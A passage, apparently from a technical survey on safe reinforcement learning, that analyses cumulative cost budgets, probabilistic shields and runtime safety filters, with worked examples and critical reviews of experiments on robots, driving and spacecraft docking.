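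A false assumption can also stay hidden for a long time. If the policy itself starts braking 1.5 m from the wall, the robot stops safely even on the wet floor, and the filter's error has no effect. Engineers may then retrain the policy to be faster without checking the filter again, since the proof does not depend on the policy. The new policy brakes later, and the engineers discover the error only when the robot hits the wall.

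MCAS similarly relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was safe on almost every flight. KNKT cites 25 false or genuine stall warnings at or shortly after take-off in the Boeing 737 fleet over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, most of them caused by faulty angle-of-attack sensors. When the sensor on flight 610 was wrong, MCAS repeatedly acted on its readings. Less than five months later, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after another erroneous reading, killing 157 people.

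Operators can catch some false assumptions before they cause harm by testing them. The robot could brake hard once in open space at the start of each shift and compare its deceleration with the assumed 2 m/s². On the wet floor it would measure 1.5 m/s², and the filter could switch to a larger safety margin before the robot approached a wall.

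## Enforcing a cumulative budget while the system runs

A cap on the total cost of each episode falls between a budget on the average cost and a filter that forbids every violation. The system can use its budget at any point in the episode but can never exceed it. This suits costs that add up, such as battery use, motor wear or the money a software agent spends.

The cap can reduce reward substantially. Under an average budget of 2, the robot that chose between "fast" and "slow" could earn an average of 8 by tossing a coin. Under a cap of 2, it can never choose fast, which costs 4, so it earns only slow's reward of 6. The loss disappears if the robot can use its budget in smaller amounts. By going fast for half of each trip, it would earn 8 at a cost of exactly 2 every time.

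### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the policy an additional input, the remaining budget z. It starts at the full budget d and changes after each step:

z₀ = d

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ

Dividing the remaining budget by the discount factor γ converts it to the units of the next step, when a unit of cost counts for slightly less. The experiments used γ = 1 for this update, which reduces it to subtraction. A budget of 10 followed by costs of 3, 0 and 4 then leaves 7, 7 and 3.

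They also change the reward once the budget is overspent:

training reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) if zₜ ≥ 0, and −n if zₜ < 0

Costs are never negative, so an episode that exceeds its budget stays over budget and receives the penalty n at every remaining step. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on this reward without a Lagrange multiplier.

The extra input lets the policy take risks while it has budget left and become careful as the budget runs out. When Sootla and colleagues removed the input but kept the penalty, a policy balancing a double pendulum left much of its budget unused and performed worse. Removing the input did little harm on a single pendulum, because every episode began in nearly the same position and the policy used its budget in a similar way each time.

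If n were infinite, any policy with a nonzero chance of overspending would have an infinitely bad expected result, so the best policy would respect the cap "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. Training needs a finite n, and a finite penalty leaves some risks worth taking. For example, if overspending brings a total penalty of 1,000 and a shortcut gains 0.5 in reward, the shortcut is worth taking whenever its chance of causing an overspend is below 1 in 2,000.

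Sootla and colleagues prove that as the penalty n grows, the optimal values approach those of the problem with an infinite penalty. However, very large penalties make training harder. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs. At n = 10,000 and n = 100,000, new high-cost episodes appeared, which they attribute to numerical problems. The average score was 84 at n = 1,000 and 76 at n = 100,000.

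The trained policy also only approximates the optimal one, and nothing checks its actions while it runs. After an overspend, every action brings the same penalty, so the policy has no incentive to limit further cost. Sauté RL is therefore a form of constrained training with a stricter target, and it does not prevent overspending during training.

Sauté kept costs under the cap much more reliably than methods that target the average cost. Sootla and colleagues tested five training runs of each algorithm on 100 episodes per run. On the single pendulum, Sauté versions of three standard algorithms never exceeded the budget of 30, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO sometimes did. The next table gives episode costs during training for a robot arm with a budget of 10.

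| Method | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.2 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Lagrangian | 6.4 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| PID Lagrangian | 5.7 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Sauté | 4.5 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

CPO met the budget almost exactly on average but exceeded it in more than one episode in ten. Sauté's task score was within 1% of the unconstrained policy's.

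On the car-driving task described earlier, Sauté's mean cost was 0.22, compared with 16.7 for the plain Lagrangian method, and its score was about 3% lower. The 99th percentile of Sauté's cost was zero, so at most about 1% of episodes had any cost. To produce a mean of 0.22, those episodes must have averaged about 22 or more, which is above the budget of roughly 20.

Because the budget is only the starting value of z, one policy can serve several budgets. A policy trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than one trained only with a budget of 60.

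### Sharing the remaining budget among the remaining steps

A filter can enforce the cap on a policy that knows nothing about it. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes the constraint projection shield, which limits the cost of each step to an equal share of what is left:

τₜ = Rₜ / (T − t)

Rₜ is the remaining budget and T is the number of steps in the episode. The shield allows the proposed action if its predicted cost is at most τₜ, and otherwise uses a fallback. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps, the first limit is 0.1. If the system has used 8 by step 50, 2 remains for the other 50 steps, so the limit falls to 0.04. The shield lowers the limit further in dense or rapidly changing traffic.

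Two assumptions are enough to prove that the total stays within the budget: the shield predicts costs exactly, and a fallback costing at most τₜ is always available. The remaining budget starts at or above zero. If it is at or above zero before step t, that step costs at most Rₜ/(T − t), which is no more than Rₜ because at least one step is left. Then

Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ − cₜ ≥ 0

By induction the remaining budget never becomes negative, so the total never exceeds the budget. Lowering the limit in heavy traffic does not affect the argument.

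Unlike the induction, Tomashevskiy's own theorem about the total assumes that the step limits add up to no more than the budget. This can be false even when the shield works perfectly. In an episode without any cost, the limits rise from 10/100 to 10/1 and add up to about 52, which exceeds the budget of 10.

Apart from the traffic adjustment, the limit also never falls while the two assumptions hold. A step that uses its whole share leaves the same share for each later step, and a step that uses less leaves more. Under those assumptions, the system in the example could have accumulated a cost of at most 5 by step 50. It can only have reached 8 if some actions had higher costs than predicted or no fallback had a low enough cost. The formula therefore becomes stricter only after an assumption has failed, although Tomashevskiy describes the shield as permissive early in an episode and stricter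 as costs accumulate.

Equal shares also restrict when the system can use its budget. The shield would block a first step costing 0.5, even with a total budget of 10. If each violation costs 1, the shield blocks all violations for the first 90 steps and then, if the budget is still unused, allows ten in a row.

Tomashevskiy tested the shield in four simulated driving tasks: merging, highway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. The cost measured how close the car came to other vehicles or to the edge of the road, and the fallback was the available action with the lowest predicted risk. Averaged over four levels of change in traffic, the collision rate fell by 92%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. In merging with the largest traffic changes, however, the rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198, much less than the variation between runs.

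The baseline was the same policy without the shield, trained without a cost constraint. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering helped this policy, but it doesn't show whether tracking a budget contributed, since a filter that kept cars a fixed minimum distance apart might have done as well. The reported measures are collisions, proximity and distance, which don't directly test whether each episode's total cost stayed within its budget.

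### Estimating the cost still to come

The shield's second assumption, that a cheap fallback always exists, can fail because the shield looks only at the next step's cost. A robot with 2 left in its budget might enter a corridor for free when every way out costs 3. Each step looks affordable until none is. To allow free spending and still guarantee the cap, a filter would have to look further ahead and allow an action only if

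c(s, a) + max over possible next states s′ of V(s′) ≤ R

where V(s′) is the lowest total cost that the system can be sure of not exceeding from s′ onward. This is the least restrictive filter again, with the remaining budget as part of the state. Computing V exactly requires a model of the system, and two recent methods learn an estimate of future cost instead.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) trains a "backup critic" to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action, and a backup policy that tries to achieve it. The main policy proposes a mixture of actions and assigns each one a share of risk. If the mixture's expected cost exceeds the current budget, the shield adds just enough of the backup action to bring it within budget. In the fast/slow example with a budget of 2, a policy that always proposes fast has an expected cost of 4. The shield replaces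 fast with slow half the time, which gives an expected cost of 2 and an expected reward of 8.

ProSh therefore limits the average cost across episodes, not the cost of each one. An episode that draws fast still costs 4. The budget update also preserves only the average. Suppose an action costs nothing itself but leads, with equal probability, to a state where the lowest possible future cost is 1 or to one where it is 3. If the policy assigns the action a budget of 3, it continues with 2 in the first state and 4 in the second. The average remains 3, but the budget rises in an episode that reaches the higher-cost state.

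The guarantee depends on the critic. If its largest error for any state and action is Δ, the expected discounted cost is at most

starting budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 allows the system to exceed its budget by 10, which equals the entire budget in four of the six tasks Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used. Their proof that the shield preserves the best policy applies only to deterministic environments.

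In practice the critic was accurate enough for ProSh to stay within budget throughout training on two running robots with speed limits, and after a short initial period on two circling tasks. On two tasks with goals among hazards, ProSh's average cost was below the limit, but by less than the variation between runs. Sauté RL was safe on all six tasks and earned the highest reward on one of the running robots, but almost nothing on the two goal tasks. It lost only a little reward in Sootla and colleagues' car experiment, but they had fixed the positions of the hazards to avoid unsolvable episodes and allowed a budget of about 20, compared with 5 here, which probably explains much of the difference.

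*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) deals with policies that adapt to a new task using a record of what has happened so far, without changing their parameters. The shield takes the highest estimate of future cost from several cost critics and subtracts it from the remaining budget to get a margin. A negative margin means the action is likely to exceed the budget.

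The shield makes an action predicted to exceed the budget less likely but does not block it. It multiplies the action's weight by e raised to the margin, so the weight falls further as the predicted excess grows. With 2 left in the budget and two equally likely actions with estimated costs of 1.5 and 3, the margins are 0.5 and −1. The first action keeps its weight and the second's falls to 37% of its original value, so the policy still chooses the second action 27% of the time.

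Kwon and colleagues call the shield soft for this reason and because learned models estimate the margin. They treat the margin as a risk signal, not a certificate. They also tried blocking every action with a negative margin. The results were similar in most tasks, but that version is sensitive to errors near the threshold, and when every action has a negative margin, it has to pick the one with the lowest estimated cost. Their theory bounds how far the margin can shrink in one step, given the errors of the critic and the prediction model, but it does not show that the running system stays within budget.

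Adding the soft shield to an existing policy improved both reward and cost in several tasks. For a simulated four-legged robot, average reward rose from 248 to 324 while average cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34. On a two-legged runner, cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but reward fell by 39%. The prediction model had its largest errors on that robot, which may have made the cost estimates too pessimistic. Average cost stayed within the budget at most levels tested. The exceptions were mainly budgets close to zero, where a small underestimate of future cost can exceed the entire budget.

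### When permitted risks add up

Risk is harder to budget than cost because when a risky action turns out well, the outcome doesn't show that a risk was taken. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a system that takes four steps. At each step, the policy chooses either action A, which is always safe, or action B, which has a 10% chance of failure in the article's diagram. The probability of failure over all four steps must not exceed 10%. The question is whether a shield should allow B at the second step.

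| Rule | Uses of B allowed | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Allow B if the limit is still attainable afterward | 4 | 34.4% |
| Allow B only if the policy has not used it before | 1 | 10% |
| Never allow B | 0 | 0% |

Under the attainability rule, the shield allows B because the policy could then choose A for the rest of the episode and fail with a probability of 10%. This is true at every step, so the policy can choose B every time. If it does, it survives with probability 0.9⁴ = 65.6% and fails with probability 34.4%, more than three times the limit.

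The article acknowledges the flaw but still prefers this rule. It argues that counting past risks restricts the policy even when those risks caused no harm, and that rules that count them are hard to compute. Never allowing B works here, but in other systems this rule, like any absolute shield, can leave no action available. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable.

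The objection to counting past risks is weak for a limit on the whole episode, because the limit covers every use of B, including those that happen to end well. The attainability rule guarantees only that an acceptably safe continuation is available. Checking whether the limit is still attainable is sound for a cumulative cost, because the filter subtracts each cost from the remaining budget. The memoryless risk rule does not subtract past risks, so the policy gets a new 10% allowance at every step.

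One remedy is to fix an allowance for each step in advance. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if these allowances add up to at most ε, the total probability of failure is at most ε, provided a backup policy meets the limit from every starting state. Whether B is allowed depends on how the total is divided. Four equal allowances of 2.5% would rule it out at every step, while assigning the full 10% to one step would allow it there. For an episode with no fixed end, the allowances can shrink, as in 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on.

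A shield that remembers past risk still cannot be perfect. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* with a system that enters one of two rooms at random, with equal probability. In each room the policy can choose a safe action or one that is certain to fail, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. A policy meets the limit if it chooses the dangerous action in only one room, but always fails if it does so in both.

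In the left room, the shield has access only to what the policy proposes there. If it allows the dangerous action, it must block that action in the right room, and so interfere with an acceptable policy that takes it only in the right room. If it blocks the action in the left room, it interferes with an acceptable policy that takes it only in the left room. No shield can enforce the limit on every policy without changing some acceptable ones. This conflict disappears when the limit is zero, which is why ordinary shields can enforce their limit without changing acceptable policies.

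Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that allow some risks and exclude others. They begin by allowing only the safest actions, then work through recorded episodes. They add a risky choice, together with the history that led to it, only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The shield may change between episodes but not during one. If it could change during an episode, it could allow the dangerous action in whichever room the system had entered, and so in both.

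They compared this history-based shield with a step-by-step one, which blocks an action only if it is too much riskier than the safest action available at that moment. The table gives the probability of failure for policies trained without regard to safety and, in brackets, the share of actions each shield allowed.

| Task and limit | No shield | No risk allowed | Step-by-step | History-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
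| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 5.0% (85%) |
| Drone delivery, 5% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 0.1% (21%) | 5.0% (26%) |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |

In the power-management task, the step-by-step shield allowed every action, and the failure probability was almost ten times the limit. In the drone task, it blocked nearly all risk when the limit was 5% and blocked nothing when the limit was 20%. The history-based shield used almost exactly the allowed risk in all three cases. It needs a complete model of the system and enough recorded episodes to learn which risks are worth allowing. When the drone chose actions at random, the history-based shield allowed no more than the shield that forbids all risk.

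## Experiments with constrained training, filters and the two together

The most direct way to compare a budget with a filter is to keep the safety test the same and change only what happens when an action fails it. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulation with an inverted pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each policy had to keep its system balanced while sending as few commands as possible, because every update uses sensing, computing and network capacity. At each decision, the policy chose a command and how long to hold it, up to 0.4 seconds for the pendulum and 0.32 seconds for the others. A longer average holding time meant better performance.

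### One safety test as a penalty and as an override

The test uses a linear model to predict the tilt at the next decision. An action fails if the predicted tilt exceeds 8.6° for the pendulum, 12° for the cart-pole or 9.6° for the quadrotor. In the override version, a conventional feedback controller replaces the failed action with its own command and holds it for the shortest time allowed. In the penalty version, the failed action goes ahead, and the Lagrangian method subtracts the current multiplier from the reward. The method's budget is one failed test per 100 decisions.

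Both versions used DQN, a learning algorithm that picks from a fixed list of actions. The table gives averages over three training runs, each with 100 test episodes. The violation rate is the share of decisions at which the actual tilt exceeded the threshold. The best checkpoint is the saved policy with the highest average reward per step.

| System and policy | Holding time, penalty | Holding time, override | Violations, penalty | Violations, override |
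|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, best checkpoint | 0.304 s | 0.385 s | 7.95% | 0% |
| Pendulum, end of training | 0.193 s | 0.343 s | 43.49% | 0% |
| Cart-pole, best checkpoint | 0.149 s | 0.308 s | 0.00% | 0% |
| Cart-pole, end of training | 0.121 s | 0.150 s | 0.26% | 0% |
| Quadrotor, best checkpoint | 0.188 s | 0.281 s | 35.40% | 0% |
| Quadrotor, end of training | 0.132 s | 0.151 s | 59.35% | 0% |

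At the best checkpoints, the penalty method's holding times were 21% to 52% shorter, and it broke the limit on two of the three systems. The budget allowed its actions to fail the test at 1% of decisions, but they failed at 6% on the pendulum and 35% on the quadrotor, so the budget does not excuse these violations. Only the cart-pole checkpoint, at 0.5%, was within budget. Training was also erratic, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points in the pendulum's final violation rate across the three runs.

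The cart-pole's low violation rates are misleading because each episode ends as soon as the tilt passes 12°, so a failed episode can contribute at most one violation. A full 50-second episode with a holding time of 0.121 seconds has about 410 decisions, so a rate of 0.26% is roughly one violation per full-length episode. Haroon and colleagues report that many of these episodes ended early.

The comparison has a flaw that favours the override. The policy trained with the override also lost 100 points of reward each time the override acted, so this version combined a filter with a large fixed penalty. The multiplier in the penalty version started at zero and could rise by at most 0.0099 per update, so it would need more than 10,000 updates to reach 100. In a further test without the override, the holding time fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on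 the cart-pole, but that test also removed the fixed penalty. A run with the fixed penalty and no override would show how much each contributed.

The override's zero violations are good experimental evidence but not a hard guarantee, so the paper goes too far in describing them as true "by construction". The test checks the predicted tilt but not how fast the tilt is growing. Suppose the pendulum leans 8° and is falling outward at 29° per second. Even with full torque in the other direction, it reaches 9.2° after 0.05 seconds, the shortest holding time, which exceeds the 8.6° threshold. Haroon and colleagues prove that the backup controller does not increase an energy-like measure of imbalance in the linear model, as long as its commands stay within the motors' limits. They acknowledge that this does not cap the tilt itself.

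### Changed mass, and a quadrotor with twelve state variables

The same policies then controlled systems that were 30% lighter or heavier, while the test and the backup controller kept their original settings. With the lighter pendulum, the override acted at 30% of decisions and the holding time fell from 0.396 to 0.246 seconds. With the lighter cart-pole, it acted at 14% of decisions. The planar quadrotor hardly changed. All the systems stayed balanced, so with this much model error, the filter preserved stability but reduced performance. These tests didn't include the penalty method, so they don't show which method handles a changed mass better.

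Training on varied masses made the override mostly unnecessary. A pendulum policy trained on masses from 60% to 140% of the original needed no overrides with the lighter pendulum and had a holding time of 0.383 seconds. With the original mass, its holding time was only 0.007 seconds shorter than the single-mass policy's.

The results were quite different on a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve state variables. The penalty method also had no violations at its best checkpoint, and it held its commands slightly longer on average, for 0.312 seconds compared with 0.302. Neither method had a proof. The backup controller needs to update about every 0.037 seconds to be stable in the linear model, but the shortest holding time was 0.04 seconds, at which some errors grow by about 19% per update. The filter's fallback was therefore unreliable, but this did not affect the tests because the override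 never acted.

This experiment used both a larger system and a different learning algorithm, SAC instead of DQN. SAC handles continuous actions and rewards randomness, and Haroon and colleagues suggest that this randomness keeps the policy away from the limit. If so, the penalty method's poor results on the smaller systems may be partly due to DQN. They did not run the penalty method with SAC on those systems. Each result on the large quadrotor comes from a single training run.

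### Why a perfect filter need not reduce performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not lower the performance a policy finally reaches. Many researchers have expected a loss because a filter restricts what the policy can try during training. The theorem applies to a policy that trains with the filter on and later runs with the same filter. If this policy is within ε of the best reward possible in the filtered environment, it is also within ε of the best reward that any policy can earn without ever failing.

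The theorem needs these premises:

- The filter is the least restrictive one for the largest safe set.
- Every episode starts in that set.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time.
- Rewards are bounded, and the discount factor is below 1.

Write φ(s, a) for the action the filter carries out when the policy proposes a in state s. The best value achievable with the filter, V, satisfies

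V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). The filter never carries out an unsafe action, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) therefore ranges over exactly the safe ones, and the equation becomes

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

This is the equation for the best policy that never fails. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, it has only one bounded solution, so the two best values are equal. A policy trained in the filtered environment also earns the same reward when it later runs with the filter, because the system carries out the same actions.

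The braking robot shows why the filter must be permissive. Suppose that accelerating is unsafe, coasting earns 2 and braking earns 0, and that later rewards are the same either way. If the filter replaces acceleration with braking, the policy can still earn 2 by proposing to coast. If the filter also blocked coasting, the policy would earn 0. Blocking safe actions can therefore lower the best achievable reward, while the choice of replacement action doesn't affect it.

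The theorem compares the filtered policy only with policies that never fail. A policy that is allowed to incur some cost on average can earn more reward, as in the fast/slow example. The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes. It shows that an algorithm proved to converge on ordinary problems of this kind will also converge with the filter, if its other conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold.

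### Filters and constrained training on Safety-Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated car. In one task, it drove to a fixed goal among four pillars. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. Hitting a pillar or crossing the wall counted as a violation. They trained policies in four ways, with five runs of each:

- SAC with a rollout filter, a form of model predictive shielding that simulates up to 100 steps of a learned fallback and requires the car to come to a safe stop.
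- SAC with a value filter, in which a neural network estimates how safe the situation is and the same fallback takes over below a threshold.
- Plain SAC, where a violation ended the episode and so cost the policy its future rewards.
- CPO, the constrained training algorithm described earlier.

| Method | Violations during training | Reward, driving to a goal | Reward, circling |
|---|---|---|---|
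| SAC with rollout filter | none | same as plain SAC | highest |
| SAC with value filter | fewer than plain SAC or CPO | same as plain SAC | about the same as plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | second most (goal), most (circle) | high | lower than with the rollout filter |
| CPO | most (goal), second most (circle) | lower at first, equal after longer training | very low at first, then similar to plain SAC |

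The most informative comparison is between SAC with and without a filter, because the learning algorithm and network size are the same. The rollout filter prevented every violation without reducing the reward. On the circling task it raised the reward and sped up learning, probably because the policy spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall. The goal task is a weaker test of the theorem because, as Oh and colleagues note, the shortest path to the goal often avoids the obstacles anyway.

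The comparison with CPO is weaker evidence about filters because more than the safety method differed. SAC reuses old data and usually learns from fewer steps than CPO, which needs fresh data for each update. The paper states that all methods had the same model capacity, but its appendix gives CPO two hidden layers of 64 neurons and the SAC policies two of 256. Using SAC with a Lagrange multiplier in place of CPO would have changed only the safety method.

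The filters also benefited from 2 million steps of earlier training, which produced their fallback and safety estimate. That is 20 times as many steps as the goal task used and 13 times as many as the circling task. The violation counts exclude any failures during those steps. Leaving them out may be acceptable if the earlier training happens in simulation and the filter then protects a real car. But the rollout filter's guarantee depends on an accurate simulation of the car, which is much harder to provide for a real car than for a simulated one.

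The number of violations shows which method suits an operator who can't tolerate any collisions. It doesn't show whether CPO did what it was designed to do, since a budget on the average permits some violations. Judging that would require comparing CPO's average cost with its budget, as Haroon and colleagues' figures allow for their penalty method. Comparing rewards can be unfair to the filter, because it has to meet a stricter limit. The rollout filter still matched or beat CPO on reward, which makes its result more impressive.

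### Policies that come to depend on the filter

The theorem applies to a policy that keeps its filter. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the filter is removed. They trained 880 agents, with ten runs for each combination of task, learning algorithm, filter and way of learning from interventions, and tested every trained policy with and without its filter.

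In the docking tasks, a spacecraft must come within 20 metres of another at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer. In the two-dimensional task, policies trained with PPO and a filter that simulates its backup controller docked 92% of the time with the filter on, but only 34% of the time without it. They had learned to approach too fast and relied on the filter to slow the spacecraft down.

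Penalising each intervention during training sometimes prevented success from dropping when the filter was removed. In the two-dimensional task, success still fell from 73% to 46% without the filter. In the three-dimensional task, it was 89% with the filter and 92% without. Results also differed between training runs with the same settings. On a simpler pendulum task, PPO policies trained with the filter succeeded every time, with or without it, whether or not training penalised interventions.

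A policy can depend on the filter without this showing in its success rate. The next table gives results for PPO on the two-dimensional task with a different filter, which looks up a safe set computed in advance. The last column gives the average number of steps over the speed limit per episode and the average episode length, both without the filter.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter | Steps over the limit without filter |
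|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Filter, learning from the corrected action | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

The penalty was much more important than the filter for teaching policies to respect the speed limit. Policies trained with a filter and no penalty docked almost as often without the filter, but they broke the limit in two thirds of their steps, so their success rate alone doesn't show that they depended on it. With a penalty, violations almost disappeared, whether or not training included a filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a penalty without a filter was the most effective option overall, and that a filter with a penalty was best when training itself has to be safe.

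The last row of the table conflicts with the advice in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* to credit the reward to the action actually taken. In almost all the PPO experiments, learning from the corrected action kept the policy from improving. This is probably because PPO's updates assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions, but the filter supplied many of them. SAC can learn from actions that its policy did not choose, and it did well with corrected actions on the pendulum. So whether the advice holds depends on the learning algorithm. The docking tasks can't show whether SAC learns well from corrected actions, because it rarely docked successfully under any training method. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the rewards, which were chosen with PPO in mind, are part of the cause.

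### Action aliasing

A policy can come to depend on its filter because the filter replaces slightly unsafe and very unsafe proposals with the same action. Suppose the braking robot is close enough to the wall that the filter reduces any positive acceleration to zero. Proposals of 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s² then all make the robot coast, so they lead to the same next state and reward. The policy therefore earns no extra reward for proposing zero acceleration itself.

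*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action. Different unsafe proposals can lead to the same correction, which the paper calls action aliasing. When the safe actions form a convex set, this happens to all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to its boundary. A critic that has learned the values perfectly gives all of these proposals the same value, so its gradient can move a proposal parallel to the boundary but not toward the safe set.

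How much this matters depends on where the learning algorithm places the filter. It can treat the filter as part of the environment and learn the value of each proposal from experience. Alternatively, it can treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and calculate how a change in the proposal would change the corrected action. In the robot's case, the corrected action is

φ(a) = min(a, 0)

The filter's slope is 1 for negative proposals and 0 for positive ones. The chain rule multiplies the policy's update by this slope, so an unsafe proposal produces no update. With two-dimensional actions, only the part of the update parallel to the boundary remains.

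The best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is placed in the environment or in the policy. Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the two placements produce identical updates in algorithms such as A2C, which choose actions at random and learn the value of states but not of individual actions. The placements differ for TD3, which outputs one definite action per state. With the filter in the environment, errors in the learned critic leave a nonzero gradient for updating the policy, whereas with the filter in the policy, the gradient is exactly zero regardless of the critic's accuracy.

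Their experiments with TD3 agree with this analysis. Without any remedy, placing the filter in the environment gave clearly better results than placing it in the policy on three of four tasks: balancing a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and steering around obstacles. Results were similar on the fourth, a pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

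h = w (a − φ(a))²

With w = 0.5, proposals of 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s² incur penalties of 0.125, 0.5 and 2, so the policy now gains by moving toward the safe set. A fixed penalty per intervention, like the one in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, is the same for all three proposals. The policy still gains by crossing into the safe set, but the penalty gives no indication of which direction leads there. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often did better than fixed ones.

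When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not restore the missing gradient. One solution is to add the squared correction to the policy's loss, which pulls proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to predict all future penalties. This can move a policy into the interior of the safe set, because it also discourages safe actions that lead to corrections later.

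The second critic worked better on both balancing tasks and on energy management, where safe behaviour and good performance mostly coincide. The direct term worked better for steering around obstacles, where the best path runs along the edge of what is safe. With the better of the two remedies, putting the filter in the policy did at least as well as putting it in the environment with a penalty, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

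In principle, penalising corrections need not reduce reward. For any policy that runs with such a filter, a second policy could directly propose the actions the filter would have carried out. It would behave identically and never incur the penalty. The best achievable reward is therefore the same with or without the penalty, which only favours policies that need no correction.

In practice, policies explore by adding randomness to their actions. A policy that operates close to the limit will then be penalized for some corrections that only the randomness triggered, which pushes it further from the limit than necessary. Large penalty weights considerably worsened TD3's results on the pendulum when the filter was part of the environment, and all the remedies slightly reduced A2C's reward on the obstacle task.

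### Training a policy that can do without its filter

Wagener and colleagues, who redefined the cost to mark the first failure, designed their filter so that engineers could remove it after training. It relies on a backup policy and on Q(s, a), an estimate of the discounted probability of failure if the system takes action a and then follows the backup. The filter intervenes when

Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup action) > η

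The left side is the action's cost advantage, the amount by which it raises the risk compared with following the backup straight away. If the backup has a 1% chance of failing from the current state and the proposed action would make it 4%, the advantage is 3 percentage points. A filter with η = 2% would block that action. If Q is exact, each permitted action adds at most η to the risk, so the total over an endless episode is at most

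the backup policy's risk + η / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an η of 0.001 can add up to 10 percentage points, so the threshold has to be very small.

The method also trains the policy to avoid interventions. When one occurs, the backup keeps the real system safe, but the episode recorded for training ends there with a negative reward, so the policy loses all later reward. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this training. In Wagener and colleagues' experiments, the method caused far fewer violations during training than constrained methods did, and the finished policies ran safely without the filter. However, the policy also learns to avoid good actions that the filter blocks by mistake. If the best safe policy would often trigger the filter, the learned policy may earn much less reward than that policy would.

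A simple comparison explains why avoiding interventions makes it safer to remove the filter. Imagine running the same policy twice under identical conditions, once with the filter and once without. The two runs are the same until the filter first intervenes, so

P(failure without filter) ≤ P(failure with filter) + P(at least one intervention)

where both probabilities on the right are for whole episodes. If a filter that never fails intervenes in 1% of episodes, removing it causes failures in at most 1% of them.

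A low intervention rate per decision is not enough to justify removing an override. On the planar quadrotor, Haroon and colleagues' override acted at only 2% of decisions, but an episode has about 180 decisions, so it acted three or four times per episode on average. At that rate, the inequality gives no useful assurance about removing it. On the twelve-variable quadrotor, the override did not act in any of the 100 test episodes, so all of them would have gone the same way without it.

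Engineers could also use the inequality to combine the two methods. They could assign a cost of 1 to the first intervention in each episode and train with the filter on, using a budget of 0.01 for that cost. The filter would protect the system during training. If the filter were later removed or stopped working, a policy that met the budget would have a chance of failure per episode at most one percentage point higher, provided that conditions stayed the same. If the floor were wet, for example, the policy might need the filter far more often.

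## Language models and the agents built on them

A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token to it. Agents built on language models also call tools, such as programs that send emails or make payments. A runtime filter can check each token, tool call or finished answer, but whether it can give a hard guarantee depends on the limit it enforces.

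A program can check a decidable limit with certainty, as with the explicit limits described earlier. Examples include a ban on missing brackets or on payments above $100. A judged limit, like the implicit ones, needs a person or a trained model to assess the output, so nobody can prove that a filter for it stops every violation. Limits on output format are almost entirely decidable, while limits on harmful content are mostly judged. Limits on an agent's actions are decidable only as far as someone can write them as exact rules.

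### Masking tokens to guarantee a format

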